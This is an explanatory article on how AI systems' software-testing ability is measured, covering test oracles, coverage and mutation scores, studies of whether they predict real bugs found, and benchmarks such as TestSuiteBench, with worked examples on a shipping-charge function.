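# Evaluating and reporting how well AI systems test software

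## Software testing and the tasks set for AI systems

Software testing means looking for defects in a program and judging its quality, mostly by running it and comparing what it does with what it should do. Programmers and specialist testers have done this for decades, using tools that repeat checks people have written. AI systems built on large language models (programs that learned to produce text and code from very large collections of both) now do a good deal of this work too, including writing test code, clicking through web applications and filing bug reports. Researchers have built many benchmarks to measure how well they do it. The scores are hard to interpret without some testing vocabulary, because two systems that both "generate tests" may be doing quite different jobs.

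### What a test is

A test consists of an input, an execution and a check. For example, a test of a function that sorts numbers might take the list 3, 1, 2 as input, run the function on it once, and check that the result is 1, 2, 3. SEBoK's *Test Cases (glossary)* (2025), following an engineering standard, gives a similar list: test inputs, execution conditions and expected results. The conditions matter more as software grows, since a test of an online shop may need a logged-in customer and a stocked database for its input to make sense. The program that the test runs is called the system under test, and a set of tests is called a test suite.

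The oracle is whatever decides whether the observed behaviour is right. *SWEBOK v4*, the IEEE Computer Society's guide to software engineering, defines it as any human or mechanical agent that can give a verdict of pass or fail, and adds that the verdict is sometimes inconclusive. In the sorting test, the oracle is the list 1, 2, 3, which the programmer worked out by hand. In other cases it is a written specification, an older version of the program or, often, just a person's sense of how such a program should behave.

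A defect, also called a bug or a fault, is something wrong in the program. A failure is wrong behaviour that somebody can observe. According to ISTQB's *Certified Tester Foundation Level* (2024), the syllabus for an international testers' exam, some defects cause a failure whenever the faulty code runs, others only in particular circumstances, and a few never. *SWEeper-Bench* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Focalboard, an open-source tool for project boards. When the owner of a board shares it with a colleague, the board never appears in the colleague's sidebar. The defect is a single missing function call, but the failure appears only after nine steps across two user accounts, and the owner sees nothing wrong.

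Testers also make mistakes. One is the false alarm, a failing test or bug report about behaviour that the requirements allow. *LLM-Based Test Generation*, a survey by Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026), uses a sorting function to show how easily testers go wrong. The function must return the items in order and leave the original list unchanged. A test that checks only the returned list is too weak, because it can run every line of the function and still miss a version that overwrites the original. If two items share a sort key, a test that requires one of them to come first is wrong, because the requirements don't specify their order and the test can fail a correct function. Both tests run without trouble despite these flaws.

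Even a sound test suite cannot try every input of a realistic program, so a pass proves less than a failure. *SWEBOK v4* therefore repeats the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's remark that testing can reveal bugs but cannot establish that there are none.

### Regression testing and bug finding

Regression testing checks that changes to a program haven't broken behaviour that was correct. After changing the code, a programmer reruns the old test suite and looks for tests that used to pass and now fail. The current program can serve as the oracle if the programmer records its behaviour and checks that later versions behave the same way.

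Bug finding looks for faults in a program's current behaviour, so the program's own output cannot serve as the oracle. The expected results have to come from another source. If a test generator copies them from a faulty program, the tests will pass despite the fault and fail when someone fixes it.

A rule for filtering generated tests can suit regression testing but not bug finding. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) reports that Meta's TestGen-LLM, a tool that extends existing test suites, keeps a generated test only if it builds, passes reliably and increases coverage (the share of the code that the tests run). This filter is reasonable for regression testing, but it discards tests that fail because they have hit a real bug, along with broken tests. The number of tests that survive it therefore does not measure how well the tool finds bugs.

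Bug reproduction falls between the two. Given a user's bug report, the tester must write a test that fails on the buggy version and passes on the repaired one. After the repair, the same test confirms that the bug is fixed and can join the regression suite. Liang and colleagues treat reproduction and discovery as related abilities that draw on different information. This seems right, because a tester with a bug report already knows roughly where to look and what is wrong.

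### Kinds of testing

Unit testing, which developers usually do themselves, examines one component, often a single function, in isolation from the rest of the program. A tester can also test the finished application through its graphical interface, clicking and typing as a user would. *GUITAR-Bench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier tools that automated this, such as Monkey and Sapienz, which interacted with an app at random and detected only crashes. A model that can read the screen might also spot a wrong total or a button that does nothing.

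In property-based testing, the tester writes a rule instead of an example, and a tool checks the rule on many generated inputs. For the sorting function, one rule could be that the output contains exactly the same items as the input, and another could be that no number in the output is smaller than the one before it. Language models can also write such rules.

Fuzzing also relies on generated inputs, typically in huge numbers and often malformed, but it needs much less of an oracle. The fuzzer looks for crashes, memory errors flagged by a checking tool, or disagreements between two implementations. Testers can therefore easily fuzz a program whose purpose they barely understand, but a fuzzer set up to catch crashes will miss an invoice with the wrong amount.

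In exploratory testing, the tester works without a script, learning the program along the way and using the result of each test to design the next. Cem Kaner coined the term in 1984 for a human skill. An AI agent given an unfamiliar application and a general instruction to look for bugs faces much the same task.

The terms white-box and black-box can apply to any of the above. In ISTQB's usage, a white-box tester derives tests from the internal structure of the program and a black-box tester derives them from its specification. Writers on AI often use the same words to say whether the tester can read the source code or can only use the program from outside. The two senses don't always match, since an agent with full access to the code may still do all its testing through a browser.

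All of these methods run the program. Static testing means reading the code without running it. AI code-review tools, which comment on a proposed change before it is merged, mostly work this way.

### Models, agents, harnesses and benchmarks

A model is a trained network that takes in text, and sometimes images, and produces text. It cannot run a test or press a button on its own. The harness is the ordinary software around the model that makes this possible. It passes the model's proposed action to a command line or a browser, returns the result, and prompts the model for the next action, repeating until the task ends or the budget runs out. An agent is a model and its harness together, such as OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra in the company's harness Codex.

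A score reflects both the model and its harness. Yao and colleagues ran one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, in five harnesses and kept everything else the same, and the share of tasks it passed ranged from 35.0% to 42.5%. They still attribute most of the variation among the agents they tested to the models. But a gap of seven percentage points between two agents with different models and harnesses could come from either one.

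A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them, so that different agents face the same problems. To build one for agents that test software, researchers need to know the answers beforehand, so they need a program with documented defects, a version they trust as correct, or preferably both.

### What goes in and what comes out

The tasks that researchers set for AI testers differ mainly in what the tester receives and what it must deliver. *TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) compares its benchmark with earlier ones by what the tester receives. The earlier benchmarks include TestGenEval (tests for files in real Python projects), SWT-Bench (tests that reproduce reported bugs) and RESTestBench (tests for web services). The table adds two benchmarks in which the tester works with a running application.

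| What the tester receives | What it must deliver | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Source code, with one file to test | A test file | TestGenEval |
| Source code and a bug report | A test that fails before the repair and passes after it | SWT-Bench |
| A written requirement and a running web service | One test of that requirement | RESTestBench |
| A full specification, without the code | A full test suite | TestSuiteBench |
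| Source code, a running application and the name of a product area | A repair of a bug that the agent had to find first | SWEeper-Bench |
| A running application | Written bug reports | GUITAR-Bench |

Source code shows a tester how to call a function and which objects to build first, and many tests would never run without that knowledge. But it can also tempt the tester to treat what the program currently does as what it should do. A specification avoids that problem, but it may be vague in places. A tester with only the running application has neither source code nor a specification. Wang and colleagues contrast this setting with two easier ones, in which a GUI agent either carries out a user's instructions or follows checks that a human has written. An agent with no checks to follow has to decide for itself what to try and what would count as wrong.

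The account should also include what the tester received in training. PyTester, a model that Liang and colleagues discuss, writes tests from a description and a function signature, but its training rewards came from running tests against a reference program. Describing it as working "without code" would therefore be misleading about how it learned to write tests, even though the description is true when it writes one.

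How an AI system's testing work can be graded depends on what the system delivers. A grader can run a test file automatically on a correct program and on faulty ones, and the project can keep the file and rerun it later. If the system delivers a bug report in plain language, a person or, often, another model must judge whether it describes one of the known defects. Grading a repair measures two abilities at once, because an agent can fail by missing the bug or by fixing it badly. Some systems deliver only part of a test, such as a written scenario that a person must turn into a runnable test, or a generator that feeds a fuzzer thousands of inputs and relies on a separate tool to detect failures. The number of "tests generated" is therefore a poor basis for comparing such systems.

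### Testing an AI, and grading code that an AI wrote

Two other lines of research use nearly the same terms. In one, the AI is the system under test. *Evaluating More with Less* (Asgari and Olsthoorn, 2026), for example, treats each task in an agent benchmark as a test case and looks for ways to pick a smaller set of tasks that still gives a quick estimate of an agent's performance. This is a separate question from whether agents can test software.

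The other line uses tests to grade code that an AI wrote. In SWE-bench, a widely used coding benchmark, the agent receives a real bug report and tries to repair the program, and hidden unit tests are used to check whether the repair works. To evaluate an AI tester, researchers instead grade the AI's tests by running them on programs they already know to be correct or faulty.

The two lines of work overlap. Weak tests make code look more correct than it is. EvalPlus added tests to two popular coding benchmarks, and measured correctness fell substantially. Some systems also write tests only to produce better programs. CodeT, for instance, generates tests to choose among several candidate solutions. Liang and colleagues point out that this selection can improve even when some of the tests are incorrect, so better code does not prove that the tests were good.

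### From single functions to running applications

Between about 2020 and 2023, most evaluations of AI-written tests dealt with single functions. AthenaTest, an early neural test writer, learned from pairs of functions and their existing tests; TOGA (2022) produced only the oracle; TestPilot (2023) gave a general language model a function with its documentation and let it repair tests that failed to run. Exceptions included LIBRO (2022), which wrote tests from bug reports, and TitanFuzz (2022), which generated whole programs to fuzz deep-learning libraries. In 2024, TestGenEval and SWT-Bench introduced tasks set in real repositories, where a test has to work with a project's dependencies and conventions. Tasks have since grown much larger. Egashira and colleagues count an average of 57 tests in the reference suite for a TestGenEval task and 944 for a task in their own October 2026 benchmark,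 which asks for a test suite for an entire command-line application. SWEeper-Bench, from the same month, draws its tasks from 200 open-source web applications, and GUITAR-Bench followed in November with 20 web applications that the agent sees only through screenshots.

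## Coverage and mutation score, and whether they predict real bugs found

*Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) reviewed sixteen evaluations of AI-written tests. Almost all reported code coverage and five reported mutation scores, but only four looked at whether the tests found real bugs.

Nobody has a complete list of the bugs in a real program, so nobody can say what share of them a test suite would catch. Researchers use coverage and mutation score as stand-ins because they can compute both for any program whose tests pass. These scores are useful only if suites with high scores also tend to find more bugs.

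### Code coverage

A coverage score is a fraction: the number of items that the tests ran, divided by the number of items in the program. The types of coverage differ in what they count. Take a function that works out the delivery charge in an online shop:

```
def shipping(total):
    if total > 50:
        return 0
    return 5
```

**Statement coverage** is the fraction of executable statements that the tests run. This function has three executable statements: the `if` and the two returns. A test with a total of 80 runs the `if` and the first return, so its statement coverage is 2/3.

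**Branch coverage**, also called decision coverage, is the fraction of possible decision outcomes that the tests take. The `if` can be true or false, and the test with 80 takes only the true outcome, so branch coverage is 1/2. Branch coverage is somewhat harder to satisfy than statement coverage. For example, if the shop adds a fee when a customer asks for gift wrapping and does nothing otherwise, one test with gift wrapping runs every statement, but full branch coverage also requires a test without it.

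**Modified condition coverage** is the fraction of possible true/false combinations that tests try in decisions with several conditions. If free shipping requires a total over 50 and a loyalty card, two tests can take both branches, but the two conditions have four combinations. A decision with n conditions has 2ⁿ combinations, so full coverage of a decision with five conditions takes 32 tests. Few developers measure it, but according to *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (Inozemtseva and Holmes, 2014), the aviation standard DO-178B requires a closely related measure for the most critical aircraft software.

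### Mutation score

A test can run a faulty line without detecting the fault. Mutation analysis measures how often tests detect deliberately introduced faults. A tool such as PIT, which works on Java programs, makes many copies of the program, called mutants, each with one small change, such as an altered constant, a negated condition or a removed call. The tool then runs the test suite on every mutant. A mutant is killed if at least one test fails and survives if all the tests pass. The suite must first pass on the original program, because a test that fails without the change can't show that the change was detected.

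Some mutants, called equivalent mutants, behave exactly like the original program, so no test can kill them. Inozemtseva and Holmes give the example of a loop that adds one to a counter, starting from zero, and stops when the counter equals 10. A mutant that stops when the counter is at least 10 does the same thing, because the counter always reaches 10 before any higher number.

No algorithm can identify every equivalent mutant, and checking thousands by hand is slow, so researchers often approximate. Inozemtseva and Holmes treated a mutant as equivalent if the developers' whole test suite failed to kill it. By that rule, 35% of mutants were equivalent in one program (Apache POI) and 0.4% in another (HSQLDB). Better tests could probably have killed some of those mutants.

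There are two common versions of the score:

- Raw mutation score = mutants killed ÷ all mutants.
- Normalised mutation score = mutants killed ÷ mutants covered, meaning those whose changed line the tests run.

Researchers leave any equivalent mutants they have identified out of both the raw and the normalised score. The two scores can rank the same suites differently. Suppose suite A covers 50% of a program's mutants and kills 80% of those it covers, while suite B covers 60% and kills 70% of those. B has the higher raw score, with 42% of all mutants killed against A's 40%, but A has the higher normalised score, with 80% of covered mutants killed against B's 70%. Inozemtseva and Holmes describe the raw score as a measure of breadth and the normalised score as a measure of depth.

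### The two scores on one small function

Suppose a tester writes two tests for the shipping function, one with a total of 80 and one with a total of 20. Together they run all three statements and take both branches, so statement and branch coverage are both 100%.

Now suppose neither test contains an assertion, the line that compares the result with an expected value. The tests call the function but don't check what it returns. The table shows what each of four mutants returns for three totals.

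| Version of the function | Total 80 | Total 20 | Total 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Returns 1 instead of 0 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Returns 6 instead of 5 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| "Under 50" instead of "over 50" | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| "At least 50" instead of "over 50" | 0 | 5 | 0 |

The two tests pass on all four mutants, so the mutation score is 0 out of 4. A test without assertions can kill a mutant that crashes, but not one that only returns a wrong value.

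If the tester adds assertions that expect 0 in the first test and 5 in the second, the suite kills the first three mutants. The score rises to 75%, and coverage does not change. The last mutant survives because it returns the same charge as the original at 80 and at 20. Only a test at exactly 50, expecting a charge of 5, can kill it. That third test does not raise coverage either, although it catches a mistake that programmers do make, which is confusing "over" with "at least".

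### Studies of tests by people and older tools

Researchers had argued for years about whether coverage and mutation score predict bug finding before anyone raised the question for language models. The main difficulty was separating the effect of these scores from the effect of test suite size. A suite of a thousand tests will usually have higher coverage than a suite of ten and will usually catch more faults, because it contains more tests. Coverage and faults caught could therefore rise together even if higher coverage didn't help a suite of the same size catch more faults.

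Inozemtseva and Holmes tried to separate the effects. They drew 31,000 random suites from the developers' own tests for five large Java programs, with 1,000 at each size (3 tests, 10, 30, 100 and so on). They compared each suite's coverage with the share of mutants it killed, using Kendall's τ, which measures how well two rankings agree on a scale from −1 to 1.

When suite size was ignored, the agreement between coverage and raw kills was between 0.79 and 0.95. It was always lower among suites of equal size. For Joda Time, a library for dates and times, it dropped from at least 0.80 to about zero, while for Apache POI it stayed between 0.46 and 0.85 on the raw score. The researchers concluded that low coverage is a useful warning, but that high coverage does not show that a suite is effective.

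That study used mutants to represent bugs, which assumes that mutants resemble real bugs. Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014) tested this assumption in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, using 357 bugs that developers had found and fixed in five Java programs. They built 480 pairs of test suites, with the suites in each pair differing by one test that exposed a real bug. If the assumption holds, adding that test should also kill more mutants. It did in 75% of the pairs, whereas statement coverage rose in only 46%.

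Of the individual bugs, 73% were coupled to at least one mutant in this way. Better mutation tools could have produced such mutants for another 10%, but the researchers saw no suitable kind of mutant for the remaining 17%. Most of those bugs were wrong algorithms that somebody had to rewrite, but some were subtler. In one, the program checked whether either of two numbers was zero by multiplying them and comparing the product with zero. This check fails when two very small nonzero numbers have a product that the computer rounds to zero.

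Just and colleagues also found that mutation score tracked real bug detection more closely than statement coverage did in four of the five programs. But when a new test that caught a real bug did not raise coverage, it killed only about two extra mutants on average. A suite can therefore become able to catch a real bug while its mutation score barely changes.

They had not controlled for suite size. Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018) did so in *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?*, using real bugs from large C and Java programs. When they compared suites of the same size, the correlation between mutation score and real bugs found became weak. They also found that less than 1% of the mutants behaved like the real bugs, so the score mostly reflects mutants that have little to do with those bugs.

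Even so, the suites with the highest mutation scores found significantly more bugs than random suites of the same size. These results are compatible if bug detection increases little with mutation score in the middle of the range and more at the top, a pattern that a correlation over the whole range would not show.

The answer also depends on what researchers compare. *Code Coverage for Suite Evaluation by Developers* (2014) compared suites from many open-source projects, whereas earlier work had usually compared many suites for one program. Across projects, statement coverage predicted the share of mutants killed better than supposedly stronger kinds of coverage did. Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020), several of whom had worked on the other 2014 studies, returned to the question of suite size and proposed a method for judging how well a given set of mutants or coverage goals represents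 a particular fault. When language models began writing tests, researchers had still not settled whether coverage and mutation score predict real bugs found.

### Comparing AI models on correct code

Zhao and colleagues repeated the earlier studies with tests written by AI models. They took 318 Java methods (functions that belong to a class) from Defects4J, a collection of real bugs that includes a buggy and a repaired version of each program. They used eleven models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, and ran two of the models both with and without extended reasoning, which made 13 settings. In each setting, the model wrote one test suite from the repaired version of every method and another from the buggy version, producing 8,268 suites with 101,123 tests in total.

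A suite counted as finding the bug if at least one of its tests failed on the buggy version and passed on the repaired one. Zhao and colleagues then calculated Pearson's r, which measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line, where 1 is a perfect fit and 0 means no linear relationship. Like Inozemtseva and Holmes, they called values under 0.4 weak, 0.4 to 0.7 moderate and 0.7 to 0.9 strong.

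Their main results come from the test suites the models wrote after reading the repaired code. This imitates regression testing, with the buggy version standing in for a later change that breaks the correct program.

| What is compared | Branch coverage and bugs found | Raw mutation score and bugs found |
|---|---|---|
| The 13 settings with one another | 0.861 | 0.863 |
| Random samples of suites from all models | 0.385 | 0.475 |
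| Random samples of suites from one model | weak, typically below 0.2 | weak |
| The 13 settings, tests written from buggy code | weak | not applicable |

The first row is much more favourable than the older studies would suggest. Models whose tests covered more branches or killed more mutants also found more bugs. The correlation was weaker for statement coverage (0.617), modified condition coverage (0.573) and the normalised mutation score (0.493, not statistically significant). The normalised score probably did worse because it leaves out code the suite never ran, so a model can test a small part of each method thoroughly, score well, and miss every bug in the rest.

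How the scores were averaged also mattered. The table's figures are means of scores calculated separately for each method. Zhao and colleagues also pooled the branches from all methods and calculated a single fraction. Branch coverage then had a correlation of only 0.542 with bugs found, just short of statistical significance, and raw mutation score had one of 0.622. A few long methods can dominate a pooled score.

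Suite size, a problem in earlier work, made little difference here. When the researchers cut every suite to five tests, the correlation between average branch coverage and bugs found was 0.855. With ten tests it was 0.858, though with only three it was 0.679. They attribute the contrast with the older work to how the suites were made. Inozemtseva and Holmes drew tests at random from a whole project, so larger samples covered more of the project. A model that writes a suite for one method tends to write more tests when the method has more to test.

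### Why the correlation is strong between models and weak within one

Zhao and colleagues gave all 13 settings the same set of methods to test, so differences in average coverage mostly reflected differences between the models. The more thorough models both reach more branches and catch more bugs.

For the comparison within one model, they drew 100 of its suites at random, calculated the average coverage and the share of bugs found, and repeated this 1,000 times. Only the choice of methods changed between draws. A draw might have high coverage because it happened to include many short, simple methods, which has little to do with whether the bugs in those methods are easy to expose. The samples from all models together vary in both model and methods, which would explain why their correlations fall in between.

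Average branch coverage over a few hundred methods may help a developer choose a model. But if that model then writes a suite with 95% coverage for one method and a suite with 70% for another, the study gives little reason to think that the first suite is more likely to catch a bug.

Even the choice between models rests on only 13 data points. The correlation of 0.861 is unlikely to be due to chance, since its p-value of 0.00016 would remain significant after correcting for about 300 comparisons, and the association also appears when suite size is fixed. Its strength is much less certain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.59 to 0.96. The interval for statement coverage runs from about 0.10 to 0.87, so the data don't firmly establish that branch coverage is the better guide.

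The points are also not fully independent, because Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash each account for two of them, and several of the others are models from the same company. The models also date from 2025 or slightly earlier. If newer models all reach high coverage, their coverage will vary less, which usually weakens correlations.

Zhao and colleagues also report a Kendall's τ of 0.761 for branch coverage. Ignoring ties, this means that in about 88% of pairs of settings, the one with higher coverage also found more bugs. The order is most likely to be reversed when two models are close, so a lead of one or two percentage points in coverage is poor evidence that a model finds more bugs.

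*How well LLM-based test generation techniques perform with newer LLM versions?* (Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis, 2026) compared a plain prompt with four specialised test-generation tools on six complete Java projects, running all five approaches on GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek V3. The plain prompt scored highest, with 49.95% line coverage, 35.33% branch coverage and a mutation score of 33.82%. HITS, a tool that splits each method into smaller pieces before generating tests, reached 42.43%, 29.49% and 27.97% respectively.

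This is not enough to show that the plain prompt finds more bugs, because Zhao and colleagues compared different models given the same kind of prompt, not different tools on the same model. The plain prompt also asks for tests that achieve 100% code coverage. A score becomes a weaker guide when it is the target, since a generator can raise coverage with tests that run a lot of code and check very little. The higher mutation score reduces this concern but doesn't remove it. Zhao and colleagues list it as an open question whether techniques that raise coverage or mutation scores also find more real bugs.

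### When the code already contains the bug

In the other half of their experiment, Zhao and colleagues gave the models the buggy version of each method, which is the usual situation when looking for bugs in existing software. The correlation between coverage and bugs found was weak in every comparison, including the one between models.

In one of their examples, a method in the library Apache Commons Lang should return true if two pieces of text contain the same characters. The buggy version returned false when one was an ordinary string and the other was a StringBuilder, another Java type that holds text. A model that read the repaired version wrote a test that compared "abc" in both forms and expected true. After reading the buggy version, the same model wrote a test with the same inputs but expected false.

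Both tests run the faulty comparison, so coverage does not distinguish them. The first test catches the bug, but the second passes because its expected value is the faulty result. Models that read faulty code often treat its behaviour as intended in this way, and coverage does not measure whether the expected results are right.

Mutation analysis has a more basic problem here, because it needs a suite that passes on the unmodified program. A test that exposes the existing bug fails on that program, so the analyst has to remove it first, and the score would then measure only the tests that missed the bug. Zhao and colleagues therefore did not calculate mutation scores for the suites written from buggy code.

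Suppose the shop in the shipping example meant to offer free delivery on orders of 50 or more, but the programmer wrote "over 50". A tester who knows the policy writes a test at exactly 50 that expects a charge of 0. The test correctly fails, so the mutation tool cannot use it. A tester who only reads the code writes a test at 50 that expects 5. That test passes despite the bug, and together with the tests at 80 and 20 it kills all four mutants, for a mutation score of 100%.

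A high coverage or mutation score is mostly evidence about regression testing. Konstantinou and colleagues, for instance, removed every failing generated test before taking any measurements, and almost 43% of the generated tests did not pass. Like the filter in Meta's TestGen-LLM, this step would have removed any test that failed because of a real bug.

### Faults that survive high scores

An overall score also doesn't show which parts of a program's behaviour the tests miss. *Beyond Coverage and Mutation* (Shi, Luo et al., 2026) examined this for four models: GPT-5.4, Gemini-3.6-flash, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3-Coder-30B. Each model wrote tests for 895 complex Java functions under four prompting strategies, which produced 14,320 test files. The researchers analysed the 10,329 files that compiled, passed when run and contained more than a placeholder. As in most mutation studies, they assumed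 that the existing code was correct.

For each function, the researchers listed what a careful tester might try or check, then counted how many of these things the tests included. The first part of the list concerned inputs. When a function took a true-or-false value, the tests tried each value more than 93% of the time on average. They tried awkward inputs much less often: a null value (Java's marker for a missing object) in 34.8% of the cases where one was possible, an empty text or collection in 38.8%, and a negative number in 23.8%. These three kinds of input made up about three quarters of the input list.

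Tests can have full branch coverage and still miss inputs such as null. Shi and colleagues give the example of a function that begins by checking whether a text is null or empty. A test with an empty text and a test with ordinary text together cover both branches of the check, but neither uses null. If someone later removes the null check by accident, both tests still pass, and the program crashes the first time a user's data contains a missing value.

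The low figures may partly reflect how the researchers measured them. They derived the list from the types of the inputs, but a function may never have been meant to accept null or a negative number, and a test for such a case would have no clear expected result. Their program also could not work out the value of 29.3% of the inputs in the tests, so it may have missed some listed inputs that the tests did include. The contrast between ordinary and awkward inputs is large enough that these problems probably don't explain all of it.

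The second part of the list concerned code that handles unusual situations. In Java, a catch block runs when an error occurs. Shi and colleagues emptied these blocks one at a time and reran the tests, which detected the change in only 10.0% of cases. The tests detected 31.2% of changes to the default part of a switch statement, which handles any value the programmer did not list. Some of these mutants may be equivalent for practical purposes, since emptying a catch block that only writes to a log leaves the function's result unchanged. Even so, most of these test suites would not detect that a program's error handling had stopped working.

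The standard tool, PIT, gave much higher scores on the same functions. For ordinary `if` statements, the score was 92.7% with PIT and 44.8% with the method of Shi and colleagues. Much of this gap comes from the scoring rules. Shi and colleagues made two mutants of every condition, one always true and one always false, and gave half a point for each mutant the tests killed. In the PIT comparison, killing one mutant was enough for full credit. A suite for the shipping function that contains only the test with 80 would get half a point under Shi and colleagues' rule, because it cannot detect a version that always makes delivery free.

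PIT also produced a usable mutant for only 1.4% of the statements in which a function deliberately raises an error. A test suite could therefore leave nearly all of these statements untested without lowering its mutation score.

The last part of the list concerned the assertions. When Shi and colleagues changed a function's return value, tests that reached that line detected the change 84.2% of the time on average. This suggests that these models seldom write tests with no meaningful check, like the first version of the shipping suite. The tests were weaker on objects with several fields, such as a customer record. They usually detected the change if the mutant returned null instead of an object, but if it returned an object of the right kind filled with default values, they detected the change in only 53 of 163 cases. Many tests apparently checked that a record was returned but didn't check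 its contents.

The researchers found a similar pattern when they replaced the type of error a function raises with another type. The tests detected 62.5% of these changes. A test that accepts any error will pass even if the program reports a missing file as an invalid password.

Better prompts helped with some of this. GPT-5.4 tried null in 33% of the relevant cases when it wrote tests directly, and in 66% when it first had to write a plan of the inputs and branches to test. Adding one round of feedback about surviving mutants raised this to 69%. Catch blocks hardly benefited. GPT-5.4's tests detected 11% of the emptied blocks with a plan and 13% with feedback as well. To reach a catch block, a tester often has to make something else fail first, such as a file or a network connection, which takes more than choosing an unusual number. Complexity doesn't seem to fully explain the gaps, since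 tests for 700 much simpler functions also tended to leave out negative and empty inputs.

Shi and colleagues did not count real bugs, so their results show which kinds of fault could get past these suites but not how many did. The results do point to a limit that better averages won't fix, which is that neither score drops when a suite misses a check the programmer forgot to write, because a missing check has no lines to cover and nothing to mutate. For example, the three tests for the shipping function, with totals of 80, 20 and exactly 50, give full statement and branch coverage and kill all four mutants, but none of them tries a negative total. The function charges 5 for delivering an order worth −10, when it should perhaps refuse the order.

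## Valid tests and strong tests: writing a whole suite

A test is valid if correct software passes it, and a suite is strong if faulty software fails it. Researchers usually measure validity as the share of generated tests that pass on a trusted version of the program (the reference program), and strength as the mutation score.

Neither the validity rate nor the mutation score means much alone. A suite that only checks that 1 equals 1 has a validity rate of 100%, but its mutation score is zero because every mutant passes. If a suite's only test always fails, it kills every mutant but would also reject a correct program.

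The usual remedy is to run the suite on the reference program, throw away every test that fails, and calculate the mutation score from the rest. The always-failing test then adds nothing to the score. But this somewhat inflates the score, because the developer of a new program has no reference version and can't tell which failing tests to throw away.

Even a few wrong tests can block the release of a correct program. In an experiment by Sion and April, the AI model Claude Sonnet 5.5 built small services, such as one for booking rooms, and a separate copy of the model then tested them. Only 0.7% of the second copy's tests wrongly failed on the reference program. But after the researchers corrected a fault in their harness, they found that a rule blocking release whenever any test fails would have stopped a correct program in 8 of 15 runs.

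In two of those runs, the program still failed after the researchers removed every test that the reference program failed. The remaining tests required the service to accept passwords containing characters that a computer cannot encode. The specification neither required nor prohibited this, but the reference program happened to accept such passwords. A test that the reference program passes can therefore still reject an equally correct program.

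Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *VerifierBench*, using several correct solutions per task. They had 19 models write verifiers, programs that check whether an agent has correctly completed a task such as cancelling a booking or repairing code. Depending on the model, the verifiers accepted only 21% to 70% of correct solutions but rejected 79% to 96% of wrong ones. In the records the researchers analysed, about nine in ten rejections of correct solutions came from verifiers that rejected everything.

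Yin and colleagues added the two percentages and subtracted 100, so that a verifier that always accepts or always rejects scores 0 and a perfect one scores 100. GPT-6 Astra scored highest in the common harness, at 62.1. These figures don't carry over directly to test suites, because one overly strict check makes a whole verifier useless but lowers a suite's validity rate only slightly. But they suggest that a validity rate measured on a single reference program may be too high.

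### TestSuiteBench: a whole suite from a specification

In TestSuiteBench, by Egashira and colleagues, agents write a test suite for a whole command-line application using only its specification. The 165 applications include the search tool ripgrep and the database SQLite.

The researchers started with ProgramBench, a benchmark of 200 open-source programs with large test suites that an AI agent had written partly by observing what each program does. They removed tests that needed the internet, used too much computing power or gave inconsistent results, and dropped programs that lost too many tests. The median program has 679 reference tests.

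The developers' documentation was too incomplete to test from, so the researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol write a specification of every behaviour that the reference tests check. They had agents write a program and a test suite from this draft, and examined what went wrong. They corrected the text where it was vague or contradicted the real program, but not where an agent had misread a clear requirement. They repeated this until the specification caused fewer than 5% of the failures among the generated tests. The median specification has about 5,600 words in 23 sections.

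A manual check caught some remaining flaws. Twenty specifications gave the exact source line where the program would crash. Since changing the code shifts its line numbers, a single test that checked the error message for that line number could have killed every mutant.

To make the mutants, the researchers chose up to six reference tests for each section of the specification. For each test, an AI agent altered the program to break that test's requirement. They kept the best three mutants per section and had an agent narrow the changes in those that also broke other behaviour. They discarded a mutant if it still passed the intended test or failed more than 20% of the others. This left an average of 74 mutants per application, 73% of which fail exactly one reference test.

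Before scoring a generated suite, the researchers ran it three times on the reference program and excluded any test that failed or gave different results between runs. They ran the remaining tests on the mutants. The reference suite kills every mutant, so a score of 100% is possible. In a separate task, each agent wrote the application itself from the same specification, and the researchers measured the share of reference tests that its program passed.

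| Model | Mutation score | Validity rate | Reference tests passed by its own program | Cost of one test suite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.5% | 96.1% | 91.8% | $10.56 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50.1% | 94.3% | 92.7% | $2.18 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.9% | 88.2% | 86.2% | $1.63 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.7% | 94.4% | 86.9% | $0.89 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 28.6% | 78.1% | 66.8% | $0.14 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.3% | 74.1% | 65.4% | $0.03 |

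A high validity rate is weak evidence that a test suite is strong. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra wrote valid tests equally often, but Astra's suites killed a third more mutants. Gemini 3.8 Flash matched Sol's mutation score although its validity rate was six points lower.

### Why the suites miss faults

One possible explanation is that the agents were unsure what the program should do and avoided tests they might get wrong. To check this, Egashira and colleagues gave Sol the reference program to run as well as the specification. Sol's validity rate rose from 94.4% to 98.4%, but its mutation score rose only from 37.7% to 38.1%. Sol could look up the right output for any input it thought of, so its main problem was probably not thinking of the right inputs. The researchers tried this with only one agent.

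The tests for ast-grep, a tool that searches source code for patterns, provide an example of such a gap. The tool's `run` command must accept several files at once. One mutant searches the first file but skips the second. Sol's test gave the command a single file, so the mutant passed. Opus's test gave it two files and checked both, so the mutant failed. Sol's test was valid, and it did test the search command. The researchers often saw suites that tested the core function but left out combinations of inputs and unusual cases.

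Weak checks also let some faults through. Another mutant of ast-grep produces a script for the Zsh command-line shell when the user asks for one that completes commands in Elvish, a different shell. Opus did request the Elvish script, but it only checked that the output was long and mentioned some commands, so the Zsh script passed.

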